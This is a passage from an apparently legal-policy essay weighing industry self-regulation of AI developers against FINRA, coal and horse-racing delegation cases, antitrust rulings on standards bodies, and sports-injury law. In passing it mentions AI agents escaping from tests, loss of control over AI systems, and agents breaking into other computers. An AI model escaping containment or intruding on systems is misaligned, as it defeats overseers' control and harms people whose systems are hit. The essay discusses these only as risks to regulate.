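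A voluntary body could make up some of the difference by contract. Members might agree in advance to audits and fines, and a court would probably enforce the agreement. But a company that disliked a ruling could resign and release its model anyway, unless the contract made that expensive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point about outside testers, who "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that she wants companies to be required to fix the faults that testers find. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has asked for a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules, which seems wise given that brokers took more than 40 years to make that move.

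Statutory power has not made FINRA especially strict. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who thinks that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label a firm "restricted" if its record suggests a high risk to investors. It labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. The count may be too high, because the consultancy's clients profit from finding bad brokers, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled none.

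FINRA's rules are binding, but they do not settle what a broker owes an injured customer, because the Exchange Act generally preserves other legal remedies. Customers can bring claims for negligence or fraud, usually before arbitrators, and courts have treated the industry's rules as evidence of proper conduct. A similar AI body could fine a developer for skipping a test, but the warehouse worker in the ammonia example would keep her claim, and the developer's good standing with the body would be evidence in that claim without deciding it.

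### The constitutional limit on private lawmaking

The leading case on private lawmaking is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a scheme for setting working hours in coal mines. A 1935 Act taxed coal at 15% but refunded nine-tenths of the tax to any producer that accepted an official code, so the code was voluntary only in name. If companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with unions that represented more than half the miners, the agreement bound everyone else. Justice George Sutherland called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let some companies regulate their competitors.

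Congress tried again with coal prices. Under the new law, boards of producers proposed minimum prices, but a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), because the producers worked under the commission. Private companies may therefore help to write binding rules if a public agency makes the final decision.

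*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows that a private body's influence matters little if the agency makes the final decision. American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's needs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. The challengers argued that the FCC was rubber-stamping the figures. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, held that the nonprofit only gave advice. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, tells it how to do the work and makes the final decision.

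In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that it was probably unconstitutional for FINRA to expel a firm immediately, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A FINRA panel had found in 2022 that Alpine, a broker in Salt Lake City, had misused customers' money, and ordered it to stop. FINRA later accused Alpine of ignoring the order and began an expedited case that could have ended in immediate expulsion. The court reasoned that the firm might no longer exist by the time the SEC reversed a mistaken expulsion. It barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion from that case until the SEC had reviewed it or the time for seeking review had passed, but refused Alpine's request to halt the proceedings altogether. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

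Horse racing has produced the longest dispute. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and track safety, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could only approve or reject a proposed rule based on whether it was consistent with the Act. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was too little control because the FTC could not change a rule it thought unwise. Congress gave the FTC that power about six weeks later.

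The amendment mostly resolved the objection to the Authority's rulemaking, but not the objection to its enforcement. The Authority investigates trainers, charges them and imposes penalties, and the FTC reviews the result. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended Act in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit did the same in 2024. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in July 2024. This time it accepted the rulemaking arrangement, but it struck down the enforcement provisions because the FTC could not stop an unjustified prosecution, only reverse an unjust penalty afterward.

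On 30 June 2025, three days after it decided *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the appeals courts to reconsider, without choosing between them. Kagan's opinion in that case gives the appeals courts only partial help, because estimating the size of a fund is very different from prosecuting a horse trainer.

The constitutional test is whether a public agency keeps real control. An agency that can approve and rewrite the private body's rules probably has enough control over rulemaking. The law on enforcement is less settled, but *Alpine* suggests that a private body should not be able to put a company out of business before the agency has reviewed the decision.

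A voluntary AI body does not raise this problem, because it exercises no government power. The problem would arise at Hassabis's later stage, when a model has to pass the body's tests before release. If Congress simply made the three companies' standards binding on Meta and every other developer, the law would look much like the coal code. It would be much more likely to survive in court if the Commerce Department could rewrite the tests and decide appeals.

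Fast review would be harder to arrange. A year-long appeal is tolerable when a broker's licence is at stake, but a developer that wins after a year has an obsolete model. But if the body had to wait for the agency before blocking a model, a dangerous one might already be in use. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by reserving the emergency power for a public official, the Secretary of Commerce. Ball's licensed certifiers would also answer to a public commission.

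An agency also needs the expertise to use its legal powers. The FCC can check an estimate of telephone subsidies with a spreadsheet. But an agency without its own specialists and computers might have every power over an AI standards body that the Constitution requires and still be unable to tell when the body's tests were bad. A judge would probably uphold the arrangement, although it would give the public little protection.

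State constitutions can also limit the power a state gives to private bodies. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a foundation run by cotton growers charge other growers for killing insects. A law that protected AI developers for following "industry best practices", as the industry later defined them, might face a similar challenge. Naming a particular edition of a standard is safer, but someone then has to update the law whenever the standard changes.

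### When rivals write the standard

A voluntary body escapes the limits on public power, but competition law still applies to it because its members are rivals. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone whose business they injure can sue for three times the loss. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. They usually judge technical standards by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, and most standards pass. (American courts have applied the same Act to sports leagues.)

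The benefits depend on honest procedures, as a dispute over boilers shows. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In the early 1970s a small rival, Hydrolevel, was winning customers with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society about time delays, and the chairman then wrote the society's reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers. Hydrolevel never recovered and eventually sold its assets for scrap.

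In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme. The society had lent its authority to volunteers who worked for interested companies, and it was in the best position to prevent them from abusing that authority. An AI standards body would face the same risk if an OpenAI employee on a technical committee answered a question about whether a competitor's safeguard met the standard.

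*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on the electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many states and cities adopt as law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the association to approve plastic for more kinds of building. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting. It lost 394 to 390. The association's board found that the steel companies had broken none of its rules.

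Allied Tube argued that because so many governments copied the code, it deserved the protection that American law gives to people who lobby the government. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private group whose members included companies with money at stake. A standard deserves leniency only if its procedures keep such members from biasing the result. The founders of an AI standards body could lobby Congress freely, but the chance that legislators would later adopt its standards would not excuse them for rigging a vote inside the body.

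Excluding a rival can be unlawful too. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken competition law. It stressed that the exchange had refused to explain its decision and had given the firms no hearing, and that the SEC had no power to review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court allowed the exchange to fix brokers' commissions because the SEC was by then actively supervising those commissions.

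These two cases suggest that when federal oversight fell through, the planned AI body lost enforcement power and may also have lost some protection from competition claims. A 2004 federal law offers a smaller protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them. Organisations that notify the government and have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal avoid automatic condemnation and triple damages for their standards work.

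### Shared tests and agreed limits

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no exemption from competition law to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Three days earlier, Dario Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind, so both could be right.

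Suppose the companies agree on a common test of whether an office agent breaks into other computers. Each company can still decide when to release its agent, what to charge and whether to add further safeguards. Customers can compare the results, so the test may increase competition. Suppose instead that the companies agree not to release a more capable agent before next January. Customers have to make do with older products, and no company needs to fear that a rival will release a better one first. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, whatever the companies' reasons.

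Safety is also a weaker defence than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a profession could not exempt itself on the ground that competition was bad for the public. AI companies could argue that a delay to finish safety tests differs from a ban on bidding, and a judge might well agree to weigh its benefits. But they would risk triple damages and possibly criminal charges.

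Regulators have good reason to be wary of joint technical work, because companies have used it to avoid improving their products. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. An AI standard could have the same effect if the members treated it as the most any of them should do.

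A company that pauses alone runs none of these risks. David Sacks has pointed out that Anthropic is free to slow down whenever it likes, and the lawyer Byrne (2026) noted his point with approval in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* But if Anthropic paused alone, it might hand the lead to a rival. That possibility is the best argument for a coordinated pause, and it is also why such a pause raises concerns under competition law.

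Congress may permit part of this cooperation. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill by mid-September. The exemption would let OpenAI tell Google how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test without worrying that a competitor might allege a conspiracy. Congress passed a comparable exemption for information about cyber threats in 2015.

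As reported, the Banks–Schiff proposal covers sharing information but not agreements on how to respond to it. Google and OpenAI would probably be protected if each read the same warning and independently delayed a release, but they would need some other protection if they agreed on the length of the delay. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would therefore require a separate law or an order from an agency with the power to issue one.

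### Would it protect the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Some people in the industry also fear that the new body would exclude open-source developers from helping to set standards that may later apply to them.

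Byrne is suspicious of the evaluators themselves. He compares Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising group that wrote voluntary standards on harmful content. Republicans in Congress accused the group of using those standards to organise boycotts, and it closed in 2024, days after the social network X sued its parent organisation under competition law. The comparison is imperfect because a test for dangerous hacking is more objective than a judgment about offensive speech, but it shows that a voluntary standard can become hard to refuse once the industry's biggest customers insist on it.

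Fixed costs can also exclude competitors, though less dramatically. If outside testing cost $5 million per release, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on testing each model, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 5% and might decide not to compete at the frontier.

Hassabis answers that start-ups and academics would be exempt until they built a frontier model, and that any organisation could qualify as a frontier laboratory by building one. He also wants open-source representatives on the board. The exemption answers much of the objection, because most small companies would never have to submit a model. But the few that came close to catching up would face the full requirements just as they became a threat to the founders, under benchmarks that the founders had helped to choose. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would develop its first tests in consultation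 with the leading laboratories and only later write its own.

The critics have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the three companies, Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who would have to slow down, and Zuckerberg opposes any review before release. Sam Altman defends coordination by arguing that people become frightened when they suspect some companies will cut corners to win, and that the industry needs enough time to develop AI safely. If he is right about the danger, some loss of competition may be worth accepting. Harmful secrecy is also more likely without a common body, since a developer that finds a flaw has little reason to tell its rivals.

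How much the founders could entrench themselves depends on what they control. If the body only publishes tests that anyone can run, a small developer loses little and may save the cost of developing its own. If customers, insurers or Congress make the body's approval a condition of doing business, the founders could delay a competitor by raising a threshold or interpreting a rule strictly. The majority of independent board members that Hassabis proposed would help, but the boiler case suggests looking at the technical committees too, because the scheme against Hydrolevel needed only one letter from a committee chairman.

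## What the law lets the rules of sport decide

Sport is the best example of private rules changing what people legally owe one another. A boxer may knock an opponent unconscious and owe him no damages, although the same punch in the street would be a crime. But the law limits what the people who run a sport can decide, and the limits depend on whether the person suing is a player, a neighbour or a business rival.

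### Careless players and assumption of risk

On 25 January 1987, guests at a Super Bowl party in California went outside at half-time to play touch football on a dirt lot. They used a child-sized ball and didn't discuss rules. Kendra Knight told Michael Jewett, who was on the other team, that she would stop playing if he kept being so rough. On the next play he knocked her over and stepped on her hand. She lost her little finger after three operations failed to repair it.

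In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), Justice Ronald George of the Supreme Court of California wrote that a player in an active sport is liable for injuring another player only if the injury was intentional or resulted from conduct "so reckless as to be totally outside the range of the ordinary activity". Knight's claim failed without a trial because Jewett had been careless at most.

George based this lower duty on assumption of risk, an old doctrine that limits the claims of people who choose to face a danger. He divided it into two kinds. In secondary assumption of risk, the defendant breached a duty of care, but the claimant knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. She can still recover damages, though a jury may reduce them. If her damages are $100,000 and the jury assigns her 30% of the responsibility, she gets $70,000. In primary assumption of risk, the defendant never had a duty to protect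 her from that danger, so she gets nothing.

A danger falls into the primary category if it is inherent in the sport. A ski resort doesn't have to flatten the bumps on a run, because they are part of skiing, but it must maintain its tow ropes, because a broken rope isn't part of the sport. Other players' carelessness is inherent in many sports, since people who are trying hard to win make mistakes. George thought that lawsuits over those mistakes would make players timid even when they kept to the rules.

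George rejected the explanation that Knight had consented to being hurt. Every driver knows that other people drive carelessly, but nobody thinks that getting into a car excuses careless drivers. He also worried that two identical tackles could have different legal results if liability depended on what each injured player expected. On his approach, liability depends on the kind of activity the injured person joined and the defendant's role in it. A beginner who falls on a ski bump therefore has no claim either, even if she had never heard of ski bumps.

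Four of the seven justices agreed with George's division of the doctrine. The other three would have asked what Knight had actually accepted, but they disagreed about the answer. Two thought that anyone who had played and watched football knew that players collide. Justice Joyce Kennard would have sent the case to a jury, because the players had expected different things from a casual mixed game with no agreed rules. Her view has some force on these facts, since Knight had told Jewett what she would not accept. But George's rule is easier to apply, and a majority of the court later adopted it.

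The Supreme Court of California has since applied the doctrine outside sport. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), it held that a woman who had broken her wrist in a bumper car could not sue the amusement park for failing to prevent the collision, because bumping is the point of the ride.

### When a player breaks the rules

There was no rulebook in *Knight*, so the court did not have to decide how much one would matter. It had to decide that in a later case about a preseason baseball game between two California community colleges in January 2001. A visiting pitcher hit a Citrus College batter with a pitch. In the next half-inning, the Citrus pitcher hit a visiting player, Jose Luis Avila, in the head and cracked his helmet. Avila alleged that this was deliberate retaliation and sued the college district for failing to control its pitcher.

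The rules of baseball forbid pitchers from intentionally throwing at batters. But in *Avila v. Citrus Community College District* (2006), a majority of the California Supreme Court held that being hit on purpose is an inherent risk of the sport. Pitchers have done it for so long that players have names for such pitches, including "beanball" and "chin music", and respected managers defend it as a tactic. An umpire can eject the pitcher and a league can suspend him, but the court feared that damages would discourage pitchers from throwing lawfully near a batter's body. Avila, the batter, also complained that the host college had supplied no umpires. The court answered that the college had to avoid increasing the sport's dangers but did not have to reduce them.

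The court therefore followed the players' custom over the written rule. This is almost the reverse of *The T.J. Hooper*, where a common practice could not excuse a lack of care. The result is a little uncomfortable, because pitches have killed at least eight batters in organised baseball, and most of the majority's evidence about custom came from professionals, not college students. A dissenting judge argued that the doctrine should not cover intentional wrongs such as battery. Even the majority said that a pitcher who deliberately hit somebody waiting to bat would be in a very different position.

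An Illinois appeals court had given safety rules a larger role in *Nabozny v. Barnhill* (1975). Julian Nabozny, a high-school-age goalkeeper, was on one knee in his penalty area, holding the ball to his chest, when an opposing forward kicked him in the head and caused permanent brain damage. The rules prohibited any contact with a goalkeeper holding the ball in that area. The court held that when trained teams play an organised match under a recognised set of rules, the players have a legal duty to obey any rule meant mainly to protect them from serious injury. That principle would probably have helped Avila if it had been applied to baseball.

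But in the same opinion, the court also said that a player is liable only for deliberate, wilful or reckless conduct. It did not explain whether an innocent breach of a safety rule would be enough. *Pfister v. Shusta*, a later Illinois case, called *Nabozny* ambiguous and said that the state's settled rule for contact sports requires wilful or wanton conduct. A safety rule can help a claimant prove such conduct, because an opponent who knows the rule also knows why it exists.

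American players do sometimes have to pay damages. The *Knight* opinion cites cases against a Louisiana baserunner who ran at full speed into a second baseman standing four or five feet from the base, and against Charles Clark of the Cincinnati Bengals, who angrily struck a kneeling opponent on the back of the head. The trial judge in the Bengals case thought professional football was too violent for negligence law, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 1979 and revived the claim.

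### The English approach

English judges usually reach similar results by different reasoning. They keep the ordinary duty of care between players and adjust the standard of care to suit a fast, competitive game. The judge in *Kerr v Willis*, a football case, described the test as "the normal test in negligence cases", applied to all the circumstances.

The High Court's *Fulham Football Club v Jordan Levi Jones* (2022) reviews the main decisions. In *Condon v Basi* (1985), a player in a Sunday league match broke an opponent's leg with a late sliding tackle, his boot a foot or more off the ground, and was sent off. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence without treating the foul as conclusive. It preferred the view of an Australian judge, Frank Kitto, that a breach of a game's rules is one consideration and may be "of much or little or even no weight".

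Two horse-racing cases show that a court can depart from a sport's own verdict. In *Caldwell v Maguire* (2001), the stewards found two jockeys guilty of careless riding in a race in which a third was badly hurt. The two jockeys admitted that they should have checked whether their line was safe. The Court of Appeal still held that they had not been negligent, because any jockey might make the same mistake under the pressure of a race. In *Tylicki v Gibbons* (2021), the stewards had called a collision at Kempton Park accidental. The judge studied about four seconds of riding, in which Graham Gibbons kept pulling his horse across Freddie Tylicki's path after a first collision and a shout of warning. She found that Gibbons had shown reckless disregard for Tylicki's safety and held him liable.

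Fulham's case concerned a tackle in an under-18 match in December 2016 that ended Jordan Jones's professional career. The referee, a few metres away, gave no foul. The first judge to hear the claim decided that the tackle was "serious foul play", a red-card offence, and said that such play would "very likely" be negligent. On appeal, Mr Justice Lane held that the judge should have considered negligence separately, because football's rules were not written with civil liability in mind. Deka Chambers' *Sports Law Update* (2022) notes that Lane set the decision aside but refused to give judgment for Fulham.

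English claimants do not have to prove recklessness, though in practice it can be hard to win without it. *Czernuszka v King* (2023) confirmed that the test is whether a player took the care appropriate in all the circumstances. The claimant, a rugby player, would have won even if she had needed to prove recklessness, because the judge found the tackle reckless and dangerous.

In both countries, then, the written rules mostly serve as evidence when one player sues another. Players owe each other less because of the nature of the contest, which judges understand partly through the rules and partly through customs that the rules forbid.

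### Balls that leave the ground

People outside the game have accepted none of this. On 9 August 1947, a visiting batsman in Manchester hit a cricket ball about 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. It struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. She sued the club's committee and members.

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that the cricket club had not been negligent. Balls had reached the road only about six times in 30 years, and the road was quiet, so a reasonable person could ignore the risk. If one in every hundred such balls hit somebody, the club could expect one injury in 500 years. Lord Reid added that difficulty of prevention would not excuse a substantial risk, and that a club that could not play safely on its ground would have to play elsewhere. He was stricter than Learned Hand, whose test weighs the burden of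 a precaution against the risk it would prevent.

The outcome was different in *Miller v Jackson* (1977). The village club at Lintz, in County Durham, had played on its ground for about 70 years when a developer built houses beside it. John and Brenda Miller bought one in 1972. The club raised its fence to almost 15 feet, but six balls still went over it into the estate during the 1975 season, as many as had reached Stone's road in three decades. Nine more went over in 1976. The club offered to pay for any damage and to put a net over the Millers' garden.

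The Court of Appeal held by two votes to one that the club was liable in negligence and in nuisance, which protects people's use of their land. Lord Denning dissented with a warm defence of village cricket. A different majority then refused to order the club to stop playing, and the Millers got £400 for past and future trouble. The value of cricket to the village therefore affected the remedy but did not prevent liability.

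The rules of cricket did not decide either case. A ball hit over the boundary without bouncing scores six runs, ordinarily the most a batsman can get from one stroke. Nobody suggested that the strokes were illegal or that the clubs had broken any rule of the game. The judges considered the fence, the distances and the number of balls that had escaped, as they would have if the balls had come from a factory.

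Spectators are in an intermediate position because they choose to attend. In *Ratcliff v. San Diego Baseball Club* (1938), a bat slipped out of a player's hands and hit a woman walking through the stands. The jury cleared the player but held the stadium's owner liable, and a California appeals court upheld both findings. George relied on the case in *Knight* to show that two defendants can owe different duties over the same accident. The player only had to play with appropriate care, and the owner had to protect the most exposed part of the stands.

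### Suing the people who write the rules

A sport's governing body may also be liable for rules that leave players in danger. The leading English case followed a world title fight between Michael Watson and Chris Eubank in London in 1991. The referee stopped the fight in the last round, and Watson collapsed with bleeding inside his skull. About seven minutes passed before a doctor examined him, and nearly half an hour before he reached a hospital that could resuscitate him. He was left with serious brain damage.

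The British Boxing Board of Control, a private non-profit company, required doctors to attend fights but did not require facilities for immediate resuscitation at the ringside. In *Watson v British Boxing Board of Control* (2000), the Court of Appeal held it liable for this omission. Lord Phillips stressed that the Board controlled professional boxing in Britain. Boxers needed its licence, had to follow its rules, and reasonably relied on its medical knowledge. They were also a small, identifiable group. The Board had no insurance for the claim and eventually settled it for £400,000.

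Watson complained about his medical care, not Eubank's punches. He had accepted the risk of a brain injury, but not the risk that inadequate care would make it worse. The Board's own rules could not settle whether that care was adequate, because he was challenging those rules.

Four months earlier, the High Court of Australia had refused to impose a similar duty in *Agar v Hyde* (2000). Two young rugby players who had suffered severe neck injuries in scrums in 1986 and 1987 sued members of the International Rugby Football Board for not changing the scrum rules sooner. The court held that the members owed the players no duty of care. The members met occasionally to vote on the rules and did not control local matches, and a duty to these two players would have been a duty to everyone who played rugby anywhere. Chief Justice Murray Gleeson also thought adults should be free to choose a dangerous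 game. To order a safer scrum, a court would have to decide how dangerous rugby should be.

Two differences help reconcile the decisions. The boxing board licensed each boxer and decided what doctors had to provide at each fight, while the rugby board's members wrote general rules for strangers. Better ringside care would also have left the way boxers fight unchanged, whereas a different scrum would have changed how rugby is played. An English judge made a similar distinction in *Wattleworth v Goodwood Road Racing* (2004), after a driver died on a motor circuit. The British governing body, which had advised on the circuit's safety barriers, owed the driver a duty but had not breached it, while the more remote international body owed him no duty.

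Officials who apply the rules can be liable too. In *Smoldon v Whitworth* (1996), the Court of Appeal upheld a claim against the referee by Ben Smoldon, a 17-year-old rugby player whose neck was broken when a scrum collapsed. Special rules required junior teams to come together in stages, and the referee had not enforced them properly. The rules helped Smoldon's case a good deal because they were direct evidence of what a careful referee would have done.

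American law can reach a result close to *Watson* through the duty not to increase a sport's inherent risks. In *Mayall v. USA Water Polo* (2018), a teenage goalkeeper was hit in the face by a ball, returned to play and took further blows to the head. A federal appeals court, applying California law, let her mother sue the governing body for having no adequate concussion protocol for her team. Although the first blow was an inherent risk of water polo, sending her back into goal while injured exposed her to a risk beyond those inherent in the sport.

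An AI standards body would be more like the boxing board if it had to approve each model and set the precautions for each release, and more like the rugby board's members if it only published general advice. More control would therefore give the body more influence over safety but also a greater risk of being sued. *Watson* would not apply directly to AI, because Watson was a licensed member of the sport, while many of the people an AI system might injure would have no connection with the standards body.

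### The brain-injury claims

English courts may soon have to decide how these principles apply to dangers that players say nobody told them about. About 1,000 former rugby union and rugby league players are suing governing bodies including World Rugby, the Rugby Football Union, the Welsh Rugby Union and the Rugby Football League. They blame repeated blows to the head for conditions including early dementia, Parkinson's disease and motor neurone disease.

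The High Court's *Adam Hughes & Ors v World Rugby Limited & Ors* (2025) sets out the players' case. They allege that the governing bodies knew enough to foresee long-term brain damage but failed to warn players, to take them off the field after collisions or to reduce contact in training. They also argue that they did not consent to a risk they knew nothing about. According to the Law Gazette, the defendants reply that they took appropriate steps to reduce the risk of neurological injury, and they dispute that rugby caused the players' illnesses.

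Some of these complaints resemble *Watson* more than *Agar*. A rule that takes a concussed player off the field, or limits collisions on a training day, leaves the match largely unchanged. It is harder for the players to argue that World Rugby should have made tackling itself safer, because a judge would have to redesign the game. Their argument about consent is also harder to make if English judges, like George, look at the nature of the sport and not at each player's knowledge. But a governing body that knew more than its players would have a weak argument that they had accepted the danger.

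No court has decided any of this yet, and a trial is still a long way off. Much of the litigation so far has been about medical records. Rose (2026) reported in *Change of solicitors in rugby injury litigation gives court "comfort"* that, by August 2026, 530 of the claims had been struck out because the players' solicitors had not disclosed enough of the records. On 21 August, Senior Master Cook agreed "with some hesitation" to let those claims continue, partly because the players had hired new solicitors. He had earlier told each side to nominate 28 claims, from which the court would choose test cases.

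Footballers have brought a similar claim over heading the ball. Macdonald (2026), in *FA insist there is no link between heading in football and brain damage*, reported that 96 former players or their families were suing, including the family of the 1966 World Cup winner Nobby Stiles. The Football Association told the High Court that the link between heading and neurological damage "remains unproven". According to the law firm Freshfields, however, a coroner had concluded in January 2026 that repeated heading probably contributed to the brain disease of the former Scotland defender Gordon McQueen. That finding may help the players prove causation, but an inquest does not decide whether anyone was negligent.

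### Why leagues may agree on rules

Sports bodies also need some freedom under competition law, since their members are rivals. A car maker can sell cars without its competitors' help, but a football club needs an opponent to stage a match, and the two must agree on the size of the pitch, the number of players and what counts as a goal.

The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), though the sports body lost. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, had limited how often each university's football team could be televised and had effectively fixed the price of the broadcasts. Courts would normally condemn such an agreement without examining its effects. Justice John Paul Stevens did examine them, because college football is a product for which some agreements between competitors are "essential if the product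 is to be available at all". He found that the television plan raised prices, reduced the number of games on air, and was not necessary to the sport.

For years the NCAA relied on that opinion's approving remarks about amateurism to defend its limits on what students could receive for playing. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to treat those remarks as an exemption. It upheld an order that stopped the NCAA from capping education-related benefits, such as scholarships for graduate study and paid internships. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion accepted that judges can approve some rules with little analysis, such as the number of players on a team. But the need for common rules of play did not give universities a general right to agree on limits to athletes' pay.

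Courts therefore examine leagues' agreements more carefully, and usually uphold the ones the leagues need. AI developers could not use much of this reasoning to defend a joint pause, because each can release a model without a rival's cooperation.

### The limits in European law

The European Union's Court of Justice took a broadly similar position in *Meca-Medina v Commission* (2006). David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen finished first and second in a long-distance swimming race in Brazil in 1999, then tested positive for the steroid nandrolone. After an appeal, they received two-year bans. They argued that the permitted limit was too low because the body can produce some nandrolone naturally, particularly after a person eats certain meat.

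The court held that a rule is not exempt from competition law just because it is about sport. A restriction is acceptable if it is inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim, such as fair competition or athletes' health, and goes no further than necessary. The judges examined the governing body's rule, and the swimmers lost because they had not shown that the limit was excessive.

The International Skating Union organised skating competitions and also decided whether anyone else could. Skaters who took part in an event without its approval risked a ban, at one time for life. Two Dutch speed skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt, complained to the European Commission after a Korean company planned a new event in Dubai. In *International Skating Union v Commission* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a body with this power over rival organisers must use clear, objective and non-discriminatory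 criteria, with proportionate penalties, and that the Union's rules did not meet that standard. The court also held that the *Meca-Medina* justification is not available for agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

Most disputes of this kind go first to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Lausanne. Swiss courts can review its awards only on narrow grounds, which do not include EU competition law. *Royal Football Club Seraing v FIFA* (2025) concerned a Belgian club that had sold an investment company a share in the value of some of its players. FIFA, football's world governing body, prohibits such deals, and it fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several transfer periods. The arbitrators largely upheld the penalty, the Swiss courts upheld the award, and Belgian judges then treated the award as final.

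On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice held that they had been wrong to do so. Governing bodies make this arbitration a condition of taking part, so clubs and players have little real choice about it. Courts in EU countries must therefore be able to examine for themselves whether an award respects the basic rules of EU law, including competition law, and to set aside its effects if it does not. The Court did not hold that FIFA's ban on outside investment was unlawful, and the Belgian courts still had to consider that question.

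## Why the rules of a game differ from duties owed to outsiders

Judges leave a good deal of what happens in a match to the people playing it, and an AI developer might ask for the same treatment. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. A practice such as a game can define what counts as correct conduct within it.
2. Anyone who follows the rules of a practice acts properly.
3. AI development is a practice of this kind.
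4. So a developer that follows its industry's rules acts properly, and owes nobody anything more.

No prominent figure in the AI debate seems to have made this whole argument. The heads of the leading laboratories prefer comparisons with industries that can hurt bystanders. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency like the one for aviation, Hassabis wants his version of FINRA, and Altman wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Among serious proposals, *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) comes closest to the argument, because it would make AI engineers a profession that writes its own standards and polices itself. But the law would require engineers to hold a licence, and one aim is to take control of design away from their employers.

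People who use sports terms mostly want stricter rules. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to plans that let developers choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Pincock and Hanley's *Rules of the Game* cites drug bans and football's offside rule to argue that competition law should draw clearer lines for business. But a defendant that answers an injury claim by saying it met every industry standard is relying on something close to the second premise, so the argument deserves a proper test.

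### Rules that create an activity

The first premise is true, and *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) gives the standard defence of it. Rawls used "practice" for any activity structured by rules that define its roles, moves and penalties. People can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood outside any game, but they can steal a base or strike out only in baseball, because those actions exist only under its rules. If a batter asked for four strikes because four would be best on this occasion, people would take it as a joke. He may campaign to change the rule, but then he is acting as a reformer and not as a player.

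John Searle later turned a similar idea into a distinction between constitutive and regulative rules. As Placani explains it, a constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C" and makes possible the conduct it governs. A regulative rule has the form "Do X" or "If C, do X" and governs conduct that would exist anyway. Checkmate is impossible without the rules of chess, but people could still drive without a speed limit.

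Given this distinction, the third premise fails, at least for the conduct that matters most. Companies trained and released language models for years before any of them published a safety framework. An ammonia leak would injure the warehouse worker in the earlier example even if nobody had ever written a standard for AI agents. Rules about testing and access are therefore mostly regulative. The industry's rules do create a few statuses, such as signatory or certified model, and the industry can reasonably decide which companies and models qualify for them.

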